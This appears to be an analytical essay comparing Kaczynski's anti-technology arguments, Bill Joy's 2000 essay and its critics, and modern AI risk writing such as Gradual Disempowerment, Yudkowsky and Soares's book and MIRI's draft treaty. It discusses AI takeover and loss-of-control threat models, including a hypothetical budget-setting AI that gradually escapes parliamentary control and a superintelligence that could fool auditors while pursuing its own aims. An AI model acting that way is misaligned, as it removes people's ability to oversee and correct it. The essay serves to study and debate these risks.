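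Kaczynski considers the objection that global organisations might cooperate, since the cells of a mammal are also self-propagating systems and they normally do. He replies that mammals owe this cooperation to millions of rounds of selection among very large numbers of animals. In his view, there would be only dozens or perhaps hundreds of global systems, and the failure of one could bring down the rest before selection had produced any restraint.

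This explains why restraint is unlikely to evolve by itself, but it does not show that people cannot create it on purpose. For that, Kaczynski argues separately that nobody can rationally control a society's development. He says societies are too complex to predict, and more computing power would not help because the computers would make the society itself more complex. He acknowledges that people might still steer by frequent small corrections, like the driver of a car rolling down a rough hillside. But he answers that people disagree about where to go and that leaders have much less power than they appear to have. These problems make steering difficult, but they do not prove that every attempt must fail. Kaczynski writes that he is going "out on a limb" and cannot prove his propositions.

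Kaczynski is much gloomier about intelligent machines in the book than in the manifesto. In 1995 he refused to guess how machines in charge would behave, and he thought a human elite might live comfortably. In 2016 he predicted that competing organisations would get rid of people, including the elite, as soon as machines did their work at a lower cost. He argues that governments and companies look after old and disabled people today because they still need the majority, who would resent seeing the weak thrown away. That reason would disappear, he says, once nobody was useful.

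According to Kaczynski, for this to happen machines would only have to be better than people at the technical decisions that help an organisation survive in the short term. They could lack other human abilities, such as understanding music, showing tact or holding a conversation. He thought machines with greater general intelligence than humans were feasible, but doubted that the leading organisations would ever need them.

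Kaczynski also rejects putting a supercomputer with fixed values in charge of society. Someone would have to choose the values and find a way to give the computer absolute power. Even then, he argues, no set of values would work. Rules precise enough to settle every case would produce some decisions almost everyone found unreasonable. Vaguer rules would leave the machine to make its own judgements, so its values would no longer be fixed. He compares this to American constitutional law, where two judges can apply the same test to the same case and reach opposite results.

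### Moen's criticism

Moen examines both the manifesto and the 2016 book, and first objects that Kaczynski counts only technology's harms. Average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, thanks to inventions such as sewers, vaccines and artificial fertiliser. Reading glasses, pianos and trains have also improved billions of lives.

Moen suspects that Kaczynski leaves these benefits out because he judges natural and technological problems by different standards. Kaczynski worries about power stations failing, for example, but not about drought. He concedes that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but says that he could accept the risk "stoically". Moen asks why modern people could not be just as stoical about their own troubles. Kaczynski's reason is that disease is nobody's fault, whereas society imposes modern troubles on people. Moen points out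 that this difference matters for assigning blame, but not for comparing how well people live, which is what Kaczynski is supposed to be doing.

Industrial society cannot meet these standards even when it leaves people alone. Kaczynski admits that the law allows anyone to live in the wild, as he did. But he says that an opportunity society gives people is worthless, because it keeps them "on a leash".

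Moen also complains that Kaczynski never says what he ultimately values, which could be freedom, struggle, fulfilment or naturalness. The manifesto's many factual claims make this omission easy to miss. Kaczynski later partly admitted the problem. In the preface to the second edition of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski (2020) granted that the book might seem nihilistic because it said so little about positive values, and he referred readers to what he had written elsewhere about wild nature.

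Moen also objects that Kaczynski gives no argument for his claim that humanity must either return to pre-industrial life or face eradication or a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, where conditioning and drugs keep the population docile. This is not quite fair, because Kaczynski's theory of self-propagating systems is an argument for the prediction of destruction. Moen has a stronger point in saying that such confidence is hard to reconcile with Kaczynski's belief that no society can predict its own future. Kaczynski does write that it is easier to predict that something will fail than that it will work. That supports his case against utopian planners, but it doesn't justify predicting a failure as specific as the death of almost everything on Earth.

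Finally, Moen doubts that the revolution could work. To prevent industry from returning, the revolutionaries would have to burn the advanced libraries, destroy every computer holding scientific articles, and imprison, brainwash or kill everyone with an advanced scientific education. They would have to do this in every country at about the same time, since any country that kept its technology would have an advantage over the rest. Kaczynski also wants the revolutionaries to use modern technology to win and trusts them to give it up afterward, which is surprising given his cynicism about power.

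Moen still thinks two of Kaczynski's worries deserve serious attention. One is that people cannot foresee what an invention will lead to. Nobody could have known, for example, that the printing press would help set off the Reformation. The other is that technological progress resembles an arms race, in which a group that holds back loses ground to those that do not. Moen finds similar worries among philosophers who want to use technology to improve human beings. Nick Bostrom fears that competition will lead people to build powerful AI before they know how to handle it, and that the AI could wipe out humanity. In a 2012 book with Ingmar Persson, Julian Savulescu argues that human moral instincts evolved in small tribes armed with spears and are inadequate for dealing with modern weapons.

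Bostrom and Savulescu, unlike Kaczynski, believe that technology could also bring about a very good future. They recommend research on the dangers, stronger institutions and international cooperation. Savulescu also supports more surveillance and the use of social or even biological methods to make people more cooperative. Kaczynski would have regarded these measures as the sort of control he was fighting.

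### Which premises survive?

Kaczynski's account of how people could drift into dependence on machines is still valid as a warning. He wrote only that humanity "might easily" end up in that position, and Moen's criticism does not refute that. Kaczynski's warning about a small elite is also still valid, although the three fates he describes are not the only possible ones.

The claim that technology is indivisible fails. Modern medicine needs chemistry and computing, but that does not mean it needs machines that run the economy. Governments have also removed a harmful technology while keeping the rest, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Kaczynski knew of this case and attributed it to the chemicals' minor economic importance. If he was right, limits on something as valuable as advanced AI will be much harder to agree on, but his case for revolution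 requires that there be no hope of agreeing on them.

The claim that collapse would be better has the least support. Accepting it means ignoring most of technology's benefits and ranking freedom so far above life that mass death becomes acceptable, even for people who never agreed to the risk. The claim also conflicts with Kaczynski's principles of history. He held that nobody can foresee the results of a large social change, and admitted that this applied to the chaos after a breakdown, so he had no way of knowing that the survivors would be any freer.

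## Why did Bill Joy quote the manifesto, and how was he answered?

Bill Joy quoted Kaczynski's passage on intelligent machines because it had troubled him before he knew who wrote it, and he felt he had to confront it. His own argument, though, was mostly about the danger of technologies that can copy themselves and that a few people could misuse or accidentally release. He proposed giving up the most dangerous of them, which he called relinquishment. Many of the people who answered him, including two early writers on AI safety, agreed that the dangers were real but did not believe relinquishment could work.

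### How the passage reached Joy

Kurzweil printed the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and put Kaczynski's name at the end, where readers saw it only after turning the page. In a dialogue with an imaginary reader at the end of the chapter, he admits he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with. He thinks people already depend on computers as heavily as Kaczynski feared, and that only the machines' intelligence is still missing. Unlike Kaczynski, he believes technology's gains are worth its risks, but he concedes that he cannot easily demonstrate this. The imaginary reader objects that having Kaczynski as a spokesman discredits the Luddites. Kurzweil accepts the objection and defends the quotation as an example of violent opposition to machines, which he considered a strong possibility in the coming century.

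Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle were arguing about whether robots could be conscious. Kurzweil gave him part of the book before it came out. Joy later began handing the book to friends, who read the passage while he waited to see how they reacted when they discovered who wrote it. He also showed them a passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which he found "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Governments might delay this for a long time, he thought, by taxing the robots' output.

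Joy flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a computer designer he admired. Hillis, who was thinking of people merging with robots, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy. Kaczynski had also expected people to lose control gradually, through a series of sensible steps.

Joy saw merit in the reasoning even though Kaczynski had injured his friend Gelernter, but he never said which step convinced him. He treated the passage as a description of unintended consequences and compared them to the resistant bacteria bred by the overuse of antibiotics. On that reading, he was agreeing with a fairly modest claim, that people who change a complicated system often cannot predict what will happen.

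### What Joy was afraid of

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules). He thought these technologies were more dangerous than earlier ones partly because they can replicate. An engineered virus, unlike a bomb, can keep spreading long after its maker has lost control of it. The new technologies also depend more on knowledge than on materials. Building an atomic bomb took scarce raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy expected that one person or a small group would soon be able to do comparable harm with knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

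Joy feared that genetic engineering might let an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory release an artificial plague. On nanotechnology, he relied on Eric Drexler, who had imagined tiny "assemblers" that could build almost any product cheaply. Drexler had also warned that artificial bacteria might outcompete real ones and reduce all life to dust within days, a danger that specialists nicknamed "gray goo". Joy thought that computers would be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030. He wrote that it would be a small step from one intelligent robot to a robot species that copied itself and might replace humanity. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, with limited success, and he doubted that the work on robots would go as well as its enthusiasts imagined.

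Joy did not expect the builders to stop voluntarily, because companies were competing to profit from all three technologies. He also pointed to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Its physicists had started work for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy thought they most likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was nearly ready.

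Joy settled on relinquishment after rejecting other ways to escape the dangers. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of tiny machines, a sort of immune system for the planet, but Joy thought it might malfunction and attack the living things it was meant to protect.

### Relinquishment and its costs

Joy wanted "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge, but he never said exactly where the limits should lie. He did not want to end all genetic engineering, since he thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care.

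Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. According to Joy, the government realised that such weapons are very hard to create but easy to copy, so its own research might end up arming hostile states or terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this policy into an international ban, and a convention on chemical weapons followed in 1993.

Joy admitted that his proposal would be much harder to enforce than nuclear arms control. Inspectors can tell a bomb test from a power station, but the same laboratory equipment can produce a medicine or a deadly pathogen. Inspectors would have to check private companies as well as military sites, and computer networks as well as buildings. Joy expected people to resist the loss of privacy and companies to worry about their trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic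 oath and to report colleagues who broke the rules, even when doing so would harm them greatly.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Joy suggests. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The United States also gave up little, because it still had nuclear weapons, whereas a company that abandons a profitable line of research has no such substitute.

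### How much Joy owed to Kaczynski

Joy's argument hardly depends on the long quotation. Kaczynski predicted that power would collect in the machines or in a tiny elite, while Joy mainly feared the opposite, that destructive power would spread to anyone with the right knowledge. Joy used Kaczynski himself as an example of that danger, writing, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." Joy's case for relinquishment also depends on people being able to give up one technology and keep the rest, which Kaczynski denied they could do.

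Joy and Kaczynski are closest on robots, but Joy drew at least as much on Moravec and Kurzweil for that subject. He sometimes sounds like Ellul or Kaczynski, as when he writes that people are entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Unlike them, he thought there was still time to put limits on technology.

The quotation still attracted a lot of attention. In March 2000, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* complained that sensationalists, or perhaps business rivals of Joy's company, had pounced on it. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000) accused Joy of accepting Kaczynski's assumption that people are worth only as much as the work they do. This misreads the passage, in which Kaczynski was predicting how an elite might treat people it no longer needed. Someone can find that prediction plausible without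 sharing the elite's values. Toth-Fejel had a better objection to the prediction about dependence, citing the Amish, who choose which machines to live with, as evidence that people need not drift into it.

Kaczynski and his publisher both used Joy's essay to support Kaczynski's work. Feral House, which published his collected writings as *Technological Slavery* (Kaczynski, 2010), printed Joy's words at the front of the book to show that Joy thought well of the writings. It cut the sentence that calls the attacks murderous. It also changed Joy's statement that he saw merit in the reasoning of "this single passage", replacing those three words with "Kaczynski's writing". In his foreword, Kaczynski cited Joy to show that his prediction of disaster was "not an eccentric opinion", arguing that a man who had devoted his life to technology would hardly fear it without good reason. But Joy thought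 the disaster could be avoided, while Kaczynski claimed it was certain.

### Would society apply the brakes anyway?

Joy wanted to start a public discussion. According to Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, he gave at least one talk a week in the months after the essay appeared.

Some critics thought Joy had underestimated the forces that already hold technology back. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused him of tunnel vision. They recalled that futurists of the 1950s had promised a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties then greatly slowed the industry. In their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they added that experts in 1974 had predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the actual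 number was about 100. Genetically modified crops had met similar resistance within a year or so, as consumers boycotted them and farmers feared they would be unable to sell the harvest.

Brown and Duguid also argued that anything that replicates depends on its surroundings. A virus needs hosts and a tiny machine needs suitable materials, so people can fight both by changing the surroundings, as they did when they built sewers and started washing their hands. Brown and Duguid warned against exaggerating the threat from new technology, too. In the eighteenth century, the economist Thomas Malthus calculated that population would outrun the food supply. He was wrong, but his figures helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor. Brown and Duguid feared that exaggeration might similarly make civil liberties look like a luxury.

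Brown and Duguid's examples count strongly against the view that technology develops on its own, whoever holds it. They count less against Joy, who was trying to rouse the forces they described. Brown and Duguid partly admit this by saying that warnings such as his can help to prevent what they predict. Nuclear power is also a favorable example for their argument, because power stations take years to build in plain view, and opposition grew after accidents that people survived. Joy worried about things that a few people could make in private, and about accidents that might leave nobody to learn from them.

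Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could pick the right technologies to give up. In excerpts quoted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he points out that even after decades of living with cars, people cannot say whether they have been good or bad on balance. But Joy only needs to know whether a technology could plausibly kill everyone, which is a narrower question than whether it does more good than harm. If nobody can answer that narrower question, the uncertainty is hardly a reason to go ahead.

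### How much can people give up?

Kurzweil sided with Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible, but in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he rejected the idea of abandoning whole fields. He argued that no one could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because engineers in every industry are making things smaller for their own reasons. A ban, he said, would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. It would also mean telling cancer patients that researchers had stopped looking for certain cures.

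In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil quoted "one observer" on the unity of modern technology, then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski. He had used the same device in his book. He agreed with Kaczynski that technology's benefits and dangers are deeply entangled, but thought technology as a whole was worth having.

Yet Kurzweil thought people could reject some of technology's dangers and keep its benefits. He supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up specific designs within a field. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build a machine that can replicate in the natural environment, and could make every machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer so that a stray one could not multiply. Kurzweil also wanted regulators and police surveillance. If such rules can work, the dangerous parts of technology are at least partly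 separable from the useful ones. Kurzweil and Joy then differed in degree, but it is hard to say by how much because Joy never specified exactly what he would give up.

Kurzweil took comfort from the defences programmers had built against computer viruses. He estimated that the damage from viruses was much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers, and he expected people to respond far more vigorously to something that could kill them. But programmers improved their defences by studying one attack after another, and doctors might not get that chance with a sufficiently deadly plague.

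Max More, a philosopher who wanted technology to free people from ageing and other biological limits, was much more hostile. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to it when they had not even stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only the responsible countries gave up the technology, they would lose the means to defend themselves against the others. People would also go on dying of diseases that the forbidden research might have cured. He accepted voluntary limits where a safer method existed, and granted that runaway AI was a danger people had to keep working on.

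The disarmament argument is serious, and it applies to any limit that some countries refuse to observe. In his ethical argument, More went further than most people would. He wrote that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. His ranking has the same flaw as Kaczynski's, which put freedom above the lives of people who never agreed to the risk.

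### The early writers on AI safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that hoped to build a safe superintelligent AI. When some members of an internet mailing list mocked Joy's remark about "the further perfection of extreme evil", Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Bill Joy again* that Joy was "perfectly right" about that and that the threats were "more or less real". He called the remedies "unworkable" and attributed them to panic, but did not explain why they would fail. Two decades later, he was himself calling for an international halt to advanced AI.

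In *Existential Risks* (2002), in which he thanks Joy for discussions, Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25 per cent. Like Joy, he stressed that nanotechnology would need neither rare materials nor large factories, but he drew a different conclusion. He argued that if a technology is profitable and can be developed in secret, someone is bound to break a ban on it. A few violations of a ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer do little harm, but a single violation of a ban on machines that can eat the biosphere could cause extinction.

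Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Researchers would work on vaccines and virus detectors, for instance, while governments tried to delay biological weapons. He accepted much of Joy's programme, and wanted strict limits on the use of assemblers and thorough monitoring of everyone who had them. He went further than Joy on enforcement, because he thought responsible states should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that developed assemblers without adequate regulation. He did not consider a general halt to progress safe, since a civilisation that never developed further would also have lost its potential.

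Bostrom also refused to give up AI. He knew that a badly programmed superintelligence might kill everyone, and gave the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator. But he thought it desirable to build superintelligence early, because it could help people design defences against other dangers, especially nanotechnology. This argument depends on which danger comes first. AI has advanced very quickly, while nobody has yet built the assemblers that worried Joy and Bostrom, so the case for hurrying is now much weaker, although engineered diseases still give it some force.

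### Joy's later view and his forecast

Joy and Kurzweil eventually agreed on a limit. In October 2005, they jointly criticised the American government in a New York Times article for publishing the complete genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. They called for scientific organisations to agree on restricting such publications and for a large research programme on defences against new viruses. Their proposal combined relinquishing one particular piece of knowledge with the defensive research that Kurzweil had favoured all along.

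Joy's prediction that machines would be as intelligent as people by 2030 looked reckless to many readers in 2000. The Register wondered whether some law of nature might stop a machine from becoming smarter than its inventor. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the learning, language and common sense of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference that year had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five.

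By December 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. For mental work, Joy's date looks much more plausible than his critics' doubts. He expected nanotechnology assemblers by about 2020, which was too early, and no robot species has appeared.

Joy was also partly wrong about how AI would develop. He expected dangerous technologies to need no large facilities, but companies train the most capable AI systems in enormous data centres full of specialised chips. Inspectors could find these far more easily than a hidden biology laboratory, so limiting training is more practical than his general argument suggests. But once a system is trained, anyone who obtains the file can copy it, so his warning that people cannot take back knowledge still applies.

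## Where do the manifesto and today's AI risk arguments agree and disagree?

Kaczynski and today's AI risk writers agree that people could lose control of machines that make better decisions than they do, and that competition makes this hard to prevent. They disagree about almost everything else. Kaczynski thought nobody could limit intelligent machines without destroying industry, which he didn't think was worth keeping. AI risk writers mostly want to keep industry, and think governments or engineers could still keep the machines under control.

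### Slow drift and hostile machines

The modern argument closest to Kaczynski's passage is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that people could lose influence over society without any machine plotting against them, because AI would become a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how they expect this to happen. In the economy, AI systems replace workers and then the people who make business decisions. In culture, AI-generated material changes what people believe and enjoy, and may manipulate them. In politics, AI runs an efficient state in which citizens have no real say. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and nobody can reverse the process.

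The underlying idea is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need staff. Kaczynski made much the same argument in *The techies' wet-dreams*, a section of *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). He argued that organisations would stop looking after people once machines did their work at a lower cost, and that they might get rid of people in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require that people be got rid of, because they would count a permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe in itself.

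One commenter on the forum LessWrong accepted this idea from *Gradual disempowerment* but doubted the conclusion. The commenter thought power was more likely to end up with a few people, or with AI systems that were hostile in a more ordinary way. In his paragraph on the elite, Kaczynski had also considered rule by a few people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, are worried about hostile AI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to a review in Lawfare, they expect someone to build a superintelligence because companies openly plan to and could profit enormously, AI may soon do AI research itself, and no law of physics prevents it. They argue that its makers would then lose control of it by default, which they regard as an easy prediction (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds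 It, Everyone Dies”*).

In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski wrote that he was not suggesting "that the machines would willfully seize power". He also refused to guess how machines in charge would behave, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think people can foresee the outcome even if they cannot foresee the details. In Kaczynski's account, people first become dependent on the machines, but the superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares describe could be deadly even if nobody had relied on it.

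| | Kaczynski's manifesto | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is out of control? | Technology as a whole | Institutions that no longer need people | A superintelligence with aims its makers did not intend |
| How do people lose control? | They come to depend on machines' decisions | They hand over work and decisions because AI does them better | They build something that can defeat them |
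| Is reform possible? | No | Perhaps | Yes, if governments act before anyone builds it |
| What is worth saving? | Freedom and wild nature | Human influence over a modern society | Human life and nearly all technology |
| What should people do? | Bring down industrial society | Develop new safeguards, both political and technical | Ban superintelligence by treaty |

### An AI system that sets the budget

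Suppose a finance ministry starts using an AI system to forecast tax revenue. The forecasts are better than the staff's, so ministers ask the system to suggest each department's budget. At first officials check every figure. They find few mistakes, and their own corrections usually make the figures worse, so they check less.

Over the next ten years the system starts adjusting taxes, benefits and borrowing every week instead of once a year, and bargaining with the systems that hospitals, banks and foreign governments use. Members of parliament can still vote the budget down, but none of them can predict the effect of moving a billion pounds from roads to care homes. The officials who could have drafted a budget by hand have retired. When one government overrules the system, pension payments go wrong for two months and the government loses the next election.

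Suppose also that the system aims at economic growth, and that AI now does most of the work that produces growth. Each year a little more money goes to power stations and data centres and a little less to schools and care homes. People can see that care homes are closing, but they cannot tell whether a different budget would be worse, and every expert they might ask relies on a similar system. Taxes on wages now bring in only a small share of revenue, so the government has less to lose by disappointing people.

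Kaczynski would agree with Kulveit's group that, in the ministry example, Parliament still has legal control of the budget but has lost control in practice, even though nobody seized power and each step looked sensible. The example also shows how people could see bad results and still be unable to correct them, which Kaczynski's passage doesn't explain.

Jedlička thinks that stories like this ignore how people would respond. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes the danger worse. Jedlička argues that real voters whose care homes were closing would organise, strike or elect a party that promised to scrap the system, and cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The criticism applies more strongly to Kaczynski, who claimed that resistance within the system always wears off.

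Jedlička has found a real omission, but resistance can also fail. The voters might back down after two months without pensions, or because a neighbouring country with an AI budget was growing faster. Jedlička claims only that the future has more possible outcomes than these scenarios allow, not that the voters would win. One possibility is that people's expectations cause the upheaval, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of the budget system could bring down a government before the system had done any harm.

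### From the same problem to different remedies

Kaczynski would have wanted more than the budget system switched off. He believed anyone who keeps some modern technology has to keep most of it. His example was a group of revolutionaries who also want social justice. They would need a central organisation to enforce it, fast transport and communications to run the organisation, and factories and farm machinery to feed and clothe the poor. He compared humanity's position with technology to that of an alcoholic with a barrel of wine, and he therefore wanted revolutionaries to aim only at destroying the industrial system.

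Kaczynski also expected any legal limit to fail. *Industrial Society and Its Future* predicts that no code restricting genetic engineering to a minor role could last, because the power it offers is too tempting and most of its uses look plainly good. The same reasoning would apply to a law against AI budgets. Because he also thought a free life without industry was better than a comfortable one with it, his remedy for the ministry's problem would be to abolish the ministry, along with the hospitals' computers and the power stations.

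A person who rejects those premises can look for a remedy inside the ministry. Parliament could require officials to draft a rival budget by hand every few years so that someone still knows how. It could bar the system from changing its own targets, or let a citizens' assembly choose them. If the LessWrong reader is right that a few people will hold the power, the most important rule would be to make public who sets the targets.

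Technical work might also help. In the comments on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, another LessWrong page, one writer argued that gradual disempowerment is exactly the problem "corrigibility" would solve. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. A second writer thought that even complete technical success would not be enough. The answer depends on how broadly corrigibility is defined. A budget system that merely accepted corrections would leave ministers as helpless as before, since they would not know what to correct. One that worked to keep them informed and able to overrule it would be much more useful, but ministers might still ignore its warnings for fear of falling behind other countries.

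Yudkowsky and Soares would expect these safeguards to fail if the system were a superintelligence with aims of its own. It could write a budget that satisfied every auditor and still paid for whatever it needed. They think governments must prevent anyone from building such a system.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty, first published in November 2025, which the United States and China would sign before other countries joined. Developers would need approval for any AI training run above 10²² floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs), and nobody could carry out one above 10²⁴. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, more than ten times that limit. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips would take several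 years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for evading the treaty.

MIRI's draft treaty permits AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and would presumably also allow a program that only forecast tax revenue. If a treaty like this worked, it would refute Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove one dangerous technology and keep the rest. But MIRI has had to concede something to him, because better chips and algorithms would let people train a dangerous system with fewer operations. The draft therefore also restricts research on both and puts chip factories under supervision. These restrictions extend far into the computer industry, but they don't affect farms, hospitals or railways.

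Kaczynski and MIRI both recognise that action in one country would not be enough. Kaczynski wanted revolutionaries to attack industry in all countries at about the same time. He admitted that dictatorships might survive and come to dominate the world, but thought the risk worth taking because he saw little difference between a democratic industrial society and a dictatorial one. MIRI cannot accept even one holdout, because it thinks a single country could build the machine that kills everyone. Its draft therefore includes inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks by governments on the facilities concerned.

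Kaczynski's prediction about tempting technologies is still the best argument against the treaty. MIRI answers that political will often looks impossible until a crisis or a shift in public opinion produces it, and that the two countries could start with smaller steps, such as tracking chips and warning each other of large training runs. This hope has some historical support, and it is enough for the treaty's supporters to reject Kaczynski's conclusion, because his case for revolution depends on reform being hopeless.

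### Does it matter that Kaczynski said it?

Shortly after Kaczynski died in 2023, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old fears about new inventions, summarised his predictions about AI in *The Unabomber was an AI doomer obviously*. The article found them very similar to current worries and called it dangerous to take his views on the subject seriously. Its headline encourages readers to reject a worry because a murderer shared it. This is the fallacy of guilt by association, since Kaczynski's views don't affect how plausible the budget example is.

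One reader replied that a madman's opinions tell people almost nothing about whether AI is dangerous, and that even an unreliable source is sometimes right. Kaczynski's agreement does not count in favour of AI risk concern either, and neither does his intelligence. Moen quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who in 1998 called the manifesto "a carefully reasoned, artfully written paper". Moen thinks this praise is exaggerated, but even if Wilson was right, readers would still have to check the reasoning. Rejecting views because Kaczynski shared them would also discredit technology enthusiasts such as Kurzweil, who agreed with much of the manifesto, and Kevin Kelly, who agreed with its picture of technology as something like an organism.

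The source of a claim matters when people have to take someone's word for it. Kaczynski's publisher printed Joy's praise so that readers would trust Kaczynski on Joy's authority, which made it essential to know what Joy had actually said. But readers can follow an argument about dependence on machines without trusting Kaczynski.

An argument's source can also be a reason not to quote it. Kaczynski killed people partly to gain readers, and citing him respectfully suggests that the method works. Moen acknowledges this harm but thinks it is worse to leave already famous ideas without careful criticism. Someone who needs only the argument about dependence can avoid the problem by citing Kulveit and colleagues instead.

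When a line of reasoning has led someone to murder, it is worth finding out which step was responsible. According to Moen, Kaczynski reasoned like a prisoner in a concentration camp, for whom everything good is outside and any escape attempt is worth making, however much suffering it causes and however likely it is to fail. A person who is sure that AI will kill everyone could come to reason the same way. It would take evidence to show that anyone has, but the reasoning is bad either way, because high stakes do not make a useless act effective and people who are not in a camp still have a great deal to lose. MIRI's draft treaty reflects this by directing governments to exhaust the alternatives before using force and to keep any harm to others small.

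### The charge of Luddism

Technology optimists often treat fear of AI as another case of Luddism, in the popular sense of hostility to progress. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Molnar (2026) observes in *The World Is Already Resisting AI* that this claim makes resistance look like murder.

Andreessen is right that delaying AI has a downside, because AI could help find cures and people will die waiting for them. But those deaths have to be weighed against the risk. Suppose a year's delay caused ten million deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration. With more than eight billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. So the dispute is about how large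 the danger is and whether delay would reduce it, and Andreessen's sentence depends on unstated answers to both questions.

By 2025 optimists were still presenting AI as a continuation of earlier progress. Molnar quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing it as "the next step in a long unfolding exponential curve of technological progress". If AI really is the next step on a familiar curve, past inventions are a good guide to it, and most of them turned out well. In September 2025, Mindplex's review *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* was very critical of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

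Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI is an exception. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they say they publicly support nuclear energy, trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test treatments, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). They even approve of London's coal-burning, which gave many bystanders lung disease, because it helped to industrialise the country and raise living standards. They object to AI because of the number of people at risk. They argue that inventors may risk their own lives, and sometimes those of customers or bystanders, but not the whole species. On another page, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that humanity should build superintelligence someday, after people have learned much more.

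Many people would find Yudkowsky and Soares's view of coal too forgiving, but no follower of Kaczynski could hold it. Kaczynski was closer to optimists like Altman, who also described AI as part of a single advance, though Kaczynski wanted to destroy that advance and Altman wanted to continue it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can choose which parts to pursue. One reader who answered Pessimists Archive made the same point, writing that the world could pause AI and still make progress in fusion reactors and organ printing.

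Pessimists Archive also made some arguments that do not depend on Kaczynski's reputation. It pointed out that more people had jobs in 2023 than ever before, although he had expected machines to leave growing numbers of less able workers without work. This counts against his forecast for simple machines, but not against his passage on dependence, which starts by supposing that machines can do everything better than people.

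Its more serious argument is that heavy regulation would help a small elite control the most powerful AI. That could well happen under a licensing system that let a few approved companies continue and shut out their rivals. MIRI's draft would ban everyone from training the most powerful AI, including those companies and the governments that signed. But it would also give two governments a veto over much of the world's computing, and they might be tempted to exempt themselves. The draft's supporters need to show that inspectors could catch a government that cheated as well as a company.

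### The charge of helping the system

Anti-technology writers attack AI safety. The blog post *I do not support AI safety* rejects the view that safe AI is the next best thing to no AI. The blogger sees "no point in helping AI grow by making it more safe", because "the true enemy here is advanced technological society". The blogger would accept a revolution if that is what it takes to get rid of AI.

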